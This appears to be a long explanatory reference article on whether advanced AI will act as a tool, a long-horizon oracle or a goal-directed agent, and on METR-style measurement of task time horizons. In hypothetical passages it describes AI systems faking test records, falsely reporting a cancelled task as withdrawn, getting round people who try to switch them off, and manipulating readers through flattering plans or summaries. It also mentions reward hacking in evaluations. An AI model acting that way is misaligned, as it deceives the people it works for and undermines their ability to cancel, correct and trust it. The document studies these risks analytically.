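# Advanced AI as an oracle that can do long tasks: the assumption and what it does to forecasts of risk and growth

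## Three expectations about advanced AI

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system that affects the world only through its answers to questions, leaving people to decide what to do. An agent chooses and carries out actions to achieve an aim, whoever set it. The chatbots of a few years ago were close to oracles, but companies have since turned many of them into agents that work for hours or days at a time.

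Some researchers expect AI to keep carrying out requests without goals of its own, however long and difficult the work becomes. Others expect that a system able to complete a long project will develop its own goals, which may differ from those of the people who assigned the project. Anyone who forecasts AI risk or economic growth assumes one of these views, often without saying so.

### How current systems answer and act

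A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It uses a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that together determine the output for a given input. Developers use an algorithm to adjust the weights a little at a time over an enormous number of examples, rather than writing them by hand.

Pre-training, the first round of adjustment, teaches the model to predict the next word of a passage. The algorithm hides the word, the model guesses it, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns a great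 deal about the world in the process, since predicting the words of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry. But its guesses cannot affect the text it is predicting, because that text has already been written.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the outcome, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. For everyday conversation, the scores come from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the result is correct is enough. Training reinforces any method that scores well, including methods that no developer thought of. On a long task, such as repairing a fault in a large program, it favours whatever habits get the job finished, such as trying another approach after a failure. Bengio and colleagues report that recent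 gains in ability have come increasingly from training after the prediction stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

A model on its own only outputs text. Developers enable it to act by adding a scaffold, which is software that feeds results back to the model and lets it use tools over many steps. The scaffold sends the model an instruction, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a request, such as a web search or a change to a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is done or the run reaches a limit on time or money. Each round is a single question and answer ("given all this, what next?"), but a series of rounds can book a flight or rewrite a program. The same model can therefore be used in both a chatbot and an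 agent.

Bengio and colleagues write that scaffolding allows models to "plan ahead, pursue goals, and interact with the world". Such a goal can exist entirely in the instruction, which a person can rewrite in a minute. It is harder to determine whether training also puts goals into the weights, where rewriting the instruction would not change them.

### What people expect

The most familiar expectation is that AI stays an oracle or a tool. A tool AI works out and explains what could be done, and people carry it out. The system could give better answers than any human expert on every subject, but people would still pick the questions and act on the answers, perhaps because the law requires a responsible person to sign, or because the systems go wrong when left alone.

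A bolder idea is the long-horizon oracle, a system that completes long, many-step tasks on request but has no goals beyond the request. One reader made the case for it in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place. The comment imagines an oracle that predicts most things better than people do. Asked how to build a fusion power plant, it could supply the design, a way to acquire the raw materials and a plan for managing the project. Shown a plan to eradicate polio, it could list the probable effects, including unintended ones, with a probability for each. Such answers have to hold up over years of events, even though the system only answers questions.

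The commenter allows for one exception. An oracle might slant its answers so that the people who follow them make the world more predictable, and its later predictions easier. The commenter thinks this unlikely, because an oracle in training cannot change the data it is predicting, so there is no reason for training to produce a system that tries to change things. This is a fair point about pre-training, but it is much weaker for a model that developers have also trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the model's actions do change its surroundings and its score depends on the change.

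The comment defends a system that only answers, since people build the plant in the fusion example. Many people have a different system in mind. A company that wants "AI that does long tasks and wants nothing" usually hopes the system will do the building too, or at least send the emails and run the code. This reference uses "the hypothesis of a long-horizon oracle" to cover both versions, although the name fits the acting version badly. The version that only answers needs very good foresight, while the version that acts needs to cope with surprises for months and then stop as soon as someone tells it to.

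People who expect AI to have goals of its own start from those surprises. Nate Soares (2023) makes the argument, with an apology for being vague, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Unexpected events keep disrupting long tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project or a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must therefore keep steering back to the same outcome whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", with no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

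Soares also claims, while admitting to giving even less argument for it, that the outcome the system steers towards need not be the one its makers trained it on or asked for. In human evolution, for example, natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in time they invented birth control. An AI with a similarly tangled set of aims would be good at getting round obstacles, including a person trying to switch it off.

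Most of the alarm comes from this further claim. A system could steer persistently towards exactly what its user asked for and stop when the user told it to. It would "want" things in Soares's sense while it worked, and it would also be a long-horizon oracle of the acting kind. So two people can agree completely about what a capable system ordinarily does and still disagree about where its target comes from and whether a new instruction replaces it.

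Keeping AI as a tool can be a policy as well as a prediction. A later reviewer of Soares's essay thought nothing in it proved that disaster would happen, and listed several ways to avoid it. One was not to build systems that carry out long projects on their own, for example by using only oracles with people in the loop. The reviewer conceded that economic pressure favors building such systems.

### A six-month project

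Suppose a firm asks an AI system to get its accounting software approved and running in a new country within six months. The work includes finding out what the tax authority requires, adapting the tax rates and invoice formats, testing the software, filing the application, answering the authority's questions and moving the first customers over. In the third month, the authority changes the format it requires for electronic invoices. In the fifth, the firm's directors cancel the whole project.

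If AI is a tool, the firm's staff run the project and the system helps. They ask what the rules are and get a clear summary. They ask for code that produces the local invoice, then read it, test it and install it. A manager signs the application and sends it. When the format changes, somebody at the firm has to notice and ask a new question; otherwise the system produces nothing and the application fails. To cancel the project, the staff just stop asking.

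A long-horizon oracle gets the whole request at once. The version that only answers gives the staff a plan with contingencies for likely problems, such as a changed invoice format, and the staff carry it out and report back. The version that acts changes the code, runs the tests, files the papers and checks the authority's website every morning. It finds the new format the day it appears, rewrites the invoice module and resubmits. It would have worked just as readily on closing the firm's business in that country, and when the directors cancel, it withdraws the application, writes a status note and stops.

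With a system that has goals of its own, the first four months might look the same. Suppose its training rewarded it for getting work past checks, and it now pursues that aim in every task. While the firm wants an approval, both aims favor getting it. They might conflict in the third month, when inventing some test records would be the quickest way to satisfy the new rule. Cheating then would be weak evidence that the system has its own goals, since a system with no aim beyond the request could do the same if the request said only "get it approved". The cancellation is the better test because it changes what the firm wants without changing the system's own aim, which gives the system a reason to leave the application open or falsely report it withdrawn.

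### Why a forecaster has to choose

A forecaster who leaves the choice open does not know whether people or the AI system will act in the forecast. If people act, the system can cause harm only through someone who believes a bad answer or intends harm, and a person at each step of the accounting project might catch the mistake. If the system acts, it can send the false test records to the tax authority before anyone at the firm has read them.

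Where an AI's aim comes from determines what a forecaster has to study. If the aim comes with the request, the forecaster can study what firms, governments and criminals will request. If it comes out of training, the forecaster also has to find out what aims the training produced. Products already blur this distinction a little. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", assistants that take on continuing responsibilities, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that they "find ways to help before you ask". In one of the company's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nobody requested that particular refund, but the wider aim of saving the user money is still the user's, or at least OpenAI's guess at it.

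The choice also affects how fast the work can go. In an invented example for the accounting project, the work without AI takes 20 weeks of research, programming and drafting, 6 weeks of staff reading, deciding and passing things on, and 8 weeks of waiting for the authority. The total is 34 weeks, well over the limit of 26. A tool that does the research, programming and drafting ten times as fast cuts the total to 2 + 6 + 8 = 16 weeks. A system that also does the staff's part ten times as fast cuts it to 2 + 0.6 + 8 = 10.6 weeks. However fast the AI becomes, the project takes at least 14 weeks with the tool and at least 8 with the acting system. If the firm didn't have to wait for an outside authority, the totals would be 8 weeks and 2.6 weeks, so letting the system act would make the project about three times as fast.

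These calculations don't depend on whether the system has goals of its own. As long as it is doing the firm's work, it finishes on the same day either way. Speed depends on who carries out the steps, while the trouble over the cancelled project depends on where the goal comes from, so a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Human bottlenecks could have a very large effect across a whole economy. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment in it and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. If that lasted ten years, ten billion AI instances could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress how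 uncertain each rate is. Even if the rates are right, most of those instances would sit idle if a person had to put every question and carry out every answer. If the instances could act, they would be more like a workforce larger than humanity, though still held up wherever a task needs a human, a limit that Genewein and colleagues also point out. The report leaves open whether AI will prove a "normal technology", with effects no bigger than those of the internet or the smartphone, or will transform technology within months.

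As of December 2026, companies sell general AI systems both as chatbots and as agents that act through their users' accounts, sometimes in the same app. ChatGPT still answers questions in a chat window, but its Dots agents keep working on a standing assignment after the user closes the app (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). They can now also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, orders groceries and calls customer service for users (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026).

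## Oracles, tools and agents defined

People who disagree about whether advanced AI will be an oracle, a tool or an agent often mean different things by the words. One standard definition is based on how output leaves the machine, and another on what the program does with a plan it has found. Neither definition determines whether the system has aims of its own.

### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

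Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition limits only how the machine can act, so it covers a pocket calculator as well as a superintelligent machine that has elaborate plans for the world but can only print text. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer in general than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

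Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three types of AI besides oracles: genies, sovereigns and tools. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group, explains that a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom defines a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a participant in the group's next discussion, *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*.

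Suppose a hospital wants shorter waiting times. An oracle tells the manager which clinics cause the delays. A genie reschedules those clinics when the manager orders it to, then stops. A sovereign has a standing mandate to keep waits short and decides for itself how. The hospital's ordinary scheduling software is a tool.

The types overlap a good deal. An oracle might be a tool with no goals, or it might be an agent that can only answer questions. A genie that receives only questions works as an oracle, and an oracle can tell people how to get whatever a genie would have got. Bostrom therefore separates the types by the safety precautions that suit each one, not by what they could ultimately achieve. The term "sovereign" also covers modest systems, such as an AI that does an ongoing office job and has no wider ambitions. One of OpenAI's Dots with a continuing responsibility comes close, except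 that it asks for approvals.

### Report the plan or carry it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used a different test to separate tools from agents. He set it out in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that tools tend to turn into agents, traces the idea to a 2011 discussion.

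Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each for things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent could make the same calculation. In Karnofsky's scheme, both programs first work out which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D. The tool then shows the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A.

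A tool can plan as well as an agent, and a programmer can turn one into the other by changing the last instruction. Karnofsky calls it a category error to describe such a tool as wanting anything. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anybody. Other writers at the time had pictured an oracle as an agent with its own goal that people try to keep confined.

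The scheme needs a clear boundary in the program between calculating and executing. Karnofsky thought most or all software had one in 2012. In a language model, the boundary is now between the weights, where the calculation takes place, and the scaffold, which executes actions, so execution is still easy to remove. But nobody wrote the calculation as an instruction to find the action that maximises P. Training produced it, and developers can't simply read off what it maximises, if it maximises anything.

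Stuart Armstrong replied to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a superintelligent tool's best plan for ending disease would be a long series of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. Nobody could judge such a plan without a summary, so the programmers need a rule for what makes a summary good. If the rule is that people will later agree the summary was good, a plan that alters people's minds until they agree gets a top score. The tool would then be selecting its reports for their effect on the reader, even though it still only reports.

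Karnofsky's tool has no reason to mislead as long as accuracy alone decides how it reports its results. Armstrong objects that any rule based on people's reactions to a summary removes this protection. An "objective" rule isn't safe either, because the best-scoring plans could sacrifice anything its designers forgot to include. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, so present chatbots fit Karnofsky's description less well than Google Maps does.

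### What the answer is chosen for

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, divides an agent's activity into five repeated steps. The agent observes the world, builds a model of it, forecasts the consequences of each possible action, chooses the action whose consequences it ranks highest, and carries it out. An agent restricted to a text channel still performs all five steps, because it acts by producing text and its reader is part of the environment it acts on. Such a system meets the 2012 definition of an oracle but is still fully an agent.

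A planning oracle differs from an agent in how it chooses a plan. Let U be how good an outcome is and π be a plan. An agent confined to text outputs the plan with the highest E[U | it outputs π], the expected value of U given that it outputs π. This value depends on whether anyone follows the plan. A planning oracle outputs the plan with the highest E[U | it outputs π and people follow π].

A health ministry might ask an AI to choose between two plans. Plan A would save 1,000 lives, but ministers dislike it so much that there is only a 10% chance they would adopt it. Plan B would save 300 and has a 90% chance. The agent values A at 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives and B at 0.9 × 300 = 270, so it recommends B. If flattery could raise A's chance to 50%, A would be worth 500, and the agent would recommend A and flatter the ministers heavily. The planning oracle compares 1,000 with 300 and recommends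 A. It scores each plan as if the ministers would follow it, so flattery adds nothing to the score.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the same argument for AI advisers in general: the expected result of an action, given that somebody takes it, does not depend on how likely they are to take it. The plan can still contain something terrible that U leaves out, but *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* points out that at least nothing in the selection favours hiding it.

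An oracle scored only on truth can still benefit from the effects of its answers when it makes forecasts that people read and act on, though not when it answers questions about arithmetic or history, where the answer can't change the facts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, invented 26 companies whose profits respond to an oracle's public predictions. If a company would earn b with no prediction, publishing the prediction o changes its profit to 0.7b + 0.6o. Suppose a company would have earned 6. If the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. The only prediction that comes true is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would therefore do best to announce 10.5, which raises the profit by three quarters even though nobody asked the oracle to influence it.

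For some questions, the oracle could give any of several predictions, and whichever it gave would come true because it gave it. An oracle that aims only to be right then has no basis for choosing among them, and its choice in effect determines the future. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), adds that someone who asks about coming dangers instead wants a warning that proves false because people act on it.

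Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the designers hide an answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone sees its answer. If F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is R = I × S(F, o). I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The best answer is then the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer, which is 6 for the company above. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that the incentive to influence the world vanishes because what happens after people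 read an answer no longer affects the reward.

This method makes published predictions less accurate. When Armstrong and O'Rourke used it to train a small neural network, the error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. For example, the company still earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The automatic system also has to score answers that nobody has seen. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody still has to test the treatment. This requirement makes the method hard to use for an oracle that writes long plans, since people can't carry out a plan they haven't read.

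The low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, may still prefer some effects to others, but it can only pick from a short list of answers that its makers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no".

### Plans, actions and aims come apart

An agent needs an aim, knowledge of its situation, an ability to plan and the means to act, but these can come from different parties. When a family has a house built, the family provides the aim, a surveyor describes the ground, an architect draws up the plan and a builder does the work. An architect can design an excellent house in a style they detest, and a chess coach can find the best move for either player. In principle, an AI system could likewise supply plans for other people's aims without having any of its own.

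The human examples don't show that training will produce such a system. Architects have their own goals, but set them aside for a fee and a professional reputation. An AI planner might also come out of training with a leaning that affects every plan it offers.

The ability to pursue a goal is also separate from access to the world. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) is a paper in theoretical computer science, where an oracle is a black box that a program can question. Wang starts with a box whose answers to a given question always follow the same probabilities, and adds two capabilities. Goal-directed control lets the box break a request into parts, question other models, check the results, revise its plan and decide when to stop. Environment access lets it read or change things such as files, databases and websites. Either capability is enough to make the oracle "agentic". A model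 that works for an hour on a proof with no outside connection has only goal-directed control, while a simple program that fetches a customer's record has environment access and hardly any control.

The caller sees only a question going in and an answer coming out, even if the system edited a company's files in between. By the 2012 definition, a system that edits files is not an oracle, so the word now covers systems it once excluded. The ability to act also makes mistakes more serious. The caller can usually fix a wrong answer from a plain oracle by asking one more question, but a wrong action can put the goal out of reach, which Wang calls goal loss. For example, a system might delete the only copy of a document it was meant to revise.

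In Wang's account, the goal comes from the request. An oracle can therefore work towards a goal for hours without having goals of its own, meaning aims that persist across tasks and that a new instruction doesn't remove.

Sources differ on whether a tool must wait for requests. A participant in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* took a tool to be something that always waits and does nothing by default. But *Superintelligence 15* describes "autonomous tools", such as a system that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging books about them without trying to bring about any particular result. The guide considers such systems plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where the designer can settle most of the direction in advance. In a project full of surprises, a person or the machine has to keep directing the work.

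### Many services and no single agent

These definitions all assume a single machine. Drexler proposes that very advanced AI could instead be a large collection of systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each system would perform bounded tasks, and together they would cover whatever a general intelligence could do. The collection is general because one of its services is developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others.

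Drexler's model case is translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and the task ends. Deep knowledge of psychology or engineering would improve the translation without giving the system a reason to do anything besides translate. For a longer job, such as designing an aircraft part, one component would discuss the request with the client, another would turn it into specifications, and others would propose, simulate and score designs. People would give feedback and choose among the designs. No component has the task of bringing about some state of the world, even though together they complete a long project.

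Drexler rejects the objection that a big enough collection of services is simply an agent. Services can compete and criticise each other's proposals, Drexler argues, and a client can choose between competing services, which makes no sense with a single agent. Nor is there a standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one set. This shows that the collection need not behave like an agent, but not that it won't. Drexler accepts that people could assemble services into an agent, and that agent-like behavior might also emerge unintentionally.

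Drexler expected pressure for efficiency to strip out abilities that a task doesn't need, but companies have since sold one general model for translation, programming and booking flights. The tasks are still mostly bounded, though the bounds now come more from the request and the scaffold than from the model being narrow.

### Hard cases

The table applies four separate questions to systems that the usual words sort badly.

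| System | What comes out | Does it choose output for its effect on the world? | Does it continue without a new request? | Does it have aims of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A number | No, arithmetic fixes the answer | No | No |
| Route planner | Suggested routes | No, if it only scores distance and traffic | Only to update a trip | No |
| Chess engine | A move or an evaluation | Only on the board | Until the game ends | It always plays to win, but only at chess |
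| Chatbot asked for a plan | Text | Partly, if training rewarded answers that people liked | No | Depends on what training put in the weights |
| The same chatbot in a scaffold | Text and actions | Yes, to get the requested result | Yes, until it finishes or reaches a limit | Same weights, so the same answer |
| Corporation | Products, payments, contracts | Yes | Yes, for decades | Yes, and they outlast its staff |

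A calculator is easy to classify as a tool and a corporation as an agent, at least at first. A corporation's aims survive the departure of everyone who works there, yet shareholders can vote to change them. It is still an agent even though its departments may pursue different goals.

The route planner's entry in the effects column can change without the driver noticing any difference. A participant in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* imagined a later Google Maps that sends drivers along different roads to reduce congestion across a whole city. Each driver still asks for a route and gets one, but the program now chooses its suggestions for the effect they will have when thousands of drivers act on them, and it may learn solutions that nobody expected.

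The chess engine is the most awkward case for the definition of a system with aims of its own. It technically qualifies, because its aim of winning persists from game to game and an opponent's request can't remove it. But a persistent aim can be harmless if its scope is small enough, and the engine's aim covers only positions on a board. It has no way to represent an opponent's bank account or its own power supply.

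Turning the chatbot into an agent takes very little work. *AI may pursue goals*, an introductory article, describes doing this by telling a planning tool to "repeatedly come up with actions that would make goal X more likely" and to execute them. The weights stay the same, so if the agent has aims that no instruction removes, the chatbot had them too, with fewer chances to act on them.

### Where the long-horizon oracle belongs

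The answer-only version of the long-horizon oracle affects the world only through its answers, and it stops after each one. It also needs to choose answers by rating plans on how well they would work if people followed them and predictions on their accuracy, without favouring self-fulfilling predictions. A system that chose its words to steer its readers would still be an oracle by the 2012 definition, but it would be pursuing a goal beyond answering the question.

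The version that acts is Bostrom's genie, not an oracle in that sense. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes such a system as one that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with limited effort and resources. In Wang's terms, it has both goal-directed control and access to an environment. It chooses actions for their effects, because that is how it gets an application approved, and it may work for months without a prompt. It is therefore an agent, even though someone else set its aim.

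An oracle that can do long tasks has no aim that outlasts the request, so cancelling the request has to remove the aim as well as the permission to pursue it.

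## What long-horizon ability is and how it is measured

The long-horizon oracle hypothesis is about long tasks, and people use "long" for at least four properties: how much working time a skilled person would need for the task, how many of its steps depend on earlier steps, how long the system runs unsupervised, and how far ahead the consequences guiding its choices are. Only the last property involves goals. Nearly all published figures measure working time.

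### Four kinds of length

The best-known measurements of long-horizon ability are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR does not count work as a long task if it can be divided into short, separate tasks, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, defines a task's horizon solely as the number of successive decisions or actions between start and completion.

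Long-horizon ability is also different from running time. A thermostat can run unattended for decades, but it only responds to one temperature reading at a time. When an AI agent succeeds at a task that would take a person two hours, it usually finishes several times faster, so a model can handle long tasks in short runs. An agent waiting for a tax authority to reply might run for eight weeks but do only twenty minutes of work.

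Foresight doesn't depend on any of these. A loan officer can approve a mortgage in ten minutes while thinking about thirty years of repayments. In reinforcement learning, designers control foresight with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, while with γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.01%. The factor applies during training, and the trained model may look more or less far ahead than the factor implies.

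A system pursues an outcome only if the prospect of that outcome affects what it does now, so long-range goals require foresight. A program could write a thousand dependent lines of a proof without foresight, by picking a plausible next line each time. In the accounting project, deciding whether to invent some test records takes seconds, but the decision can depend on how far ahead the system looks. A system that looks ahead only to this week's check might invent them, while one that looks ahead to an audit in two years might refuse, or might hide them better. In each case the system could be serving the firm's aim or its own, so its foresight doesn't reveal whose goals it has.

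People often confuse long-horizon ability with context length and long-term memory. Context length is how much text a model can take in at once, and long-term memory is whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. Chen and colleagues point out that a scaffold can carry a long task through a short context by summarising earlier work, and that a model with a huge context has no long-term memory if every session starts without information from previous ones. They also report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. Long-horizon ability is therefore a property of the model and the scaffold together, and it can't be determined from the model's weights alone.

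### From stopwatch to time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The tasks are self-contained and come with a program that scores the result. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours.

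METR then gives the AI the same instructions and runs it inside a scaffold six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking (satisfying the scoring program without doing the work) and correct the scores.

Next comes the curve. If p is the probability of success and t is the task's length, METR fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

separately for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.386/β).

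A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter. That is a factor of about 5 (2^2.31), which gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. On a 32-hour task, one doubling past the 50% horizon, the model would succeed about 35% of the time. If the same curve held for very short tasks, a user who needed 99% reliability could trust the model only with tasks of about five minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

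A model's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average over tasks, many of which it always completes or always fails. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if runs were independent, though a firm can learn which jobs a model reliably gets right.

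### Growth of the measured horizon

When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. They include these five:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
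| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

METR's horizon estimates are not precise to the minute. It put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on the smaller suite, and in March 2026 it corrected an error in its fitting that had affected its measurements. The intervals around the estimates are wide because few tasks are long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, relying on estimates for the rest.

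By early 2026 the best models' horizons were becoming too long to measure reliably. Cotra had guessed in January that the longest horizon of any model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks METR, where Cotra now works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

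The measured growth rate depends on the start date. METR found that the leading horizon doubled about every 196 days (roughly seven months) from 2019 onwards. Counting only models from 2023 onwards, it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024 onwards, every 89 days. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks, since the older task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period from 2023.

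The reported doubling time for time horizons in METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is about 3.6 months. At that rate a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some where success depends on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

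Training probably explains much of this unevenness. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a program can score a piece of code in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way for abilities that are harder to check.

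### What the reanalyses change

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every recorded time were twice the true time, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

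METR's estimates of how long tasks take people may be too short or too long. METR averages only the successful attempts, and when ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background that an employee would have. Neither error would change the doubling time much unless it grew with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish sooner and make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

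METR's formula uses a straight line in log₂ t, which assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian question this assumption. They replaced the line with a flexible curve common to all 26 models, fitted it on some groups of tasks and tested it on others. The curve predicted success better than the line on all twelve of their scores. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a task of a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart.

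The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the chart could have another flat or steep stretch beyond its longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. A model might then go from week-long to month-long tasks with little real improvement, or stay at week-long tasks while improving a lot.

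Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video-understanding tasks and another group's study of a wide range of paid work, both of which found only a weak relation between the two. Even where the relation is strong, the logistic curve is just a convenient shape. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical problems, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark and not as explanations of how a model solves problems.

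### The same kind of measurement at work

OpenAI now publishes figures on tasks that its researchers give to agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

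"Without help" is an important condition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the company's data up to the summer, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

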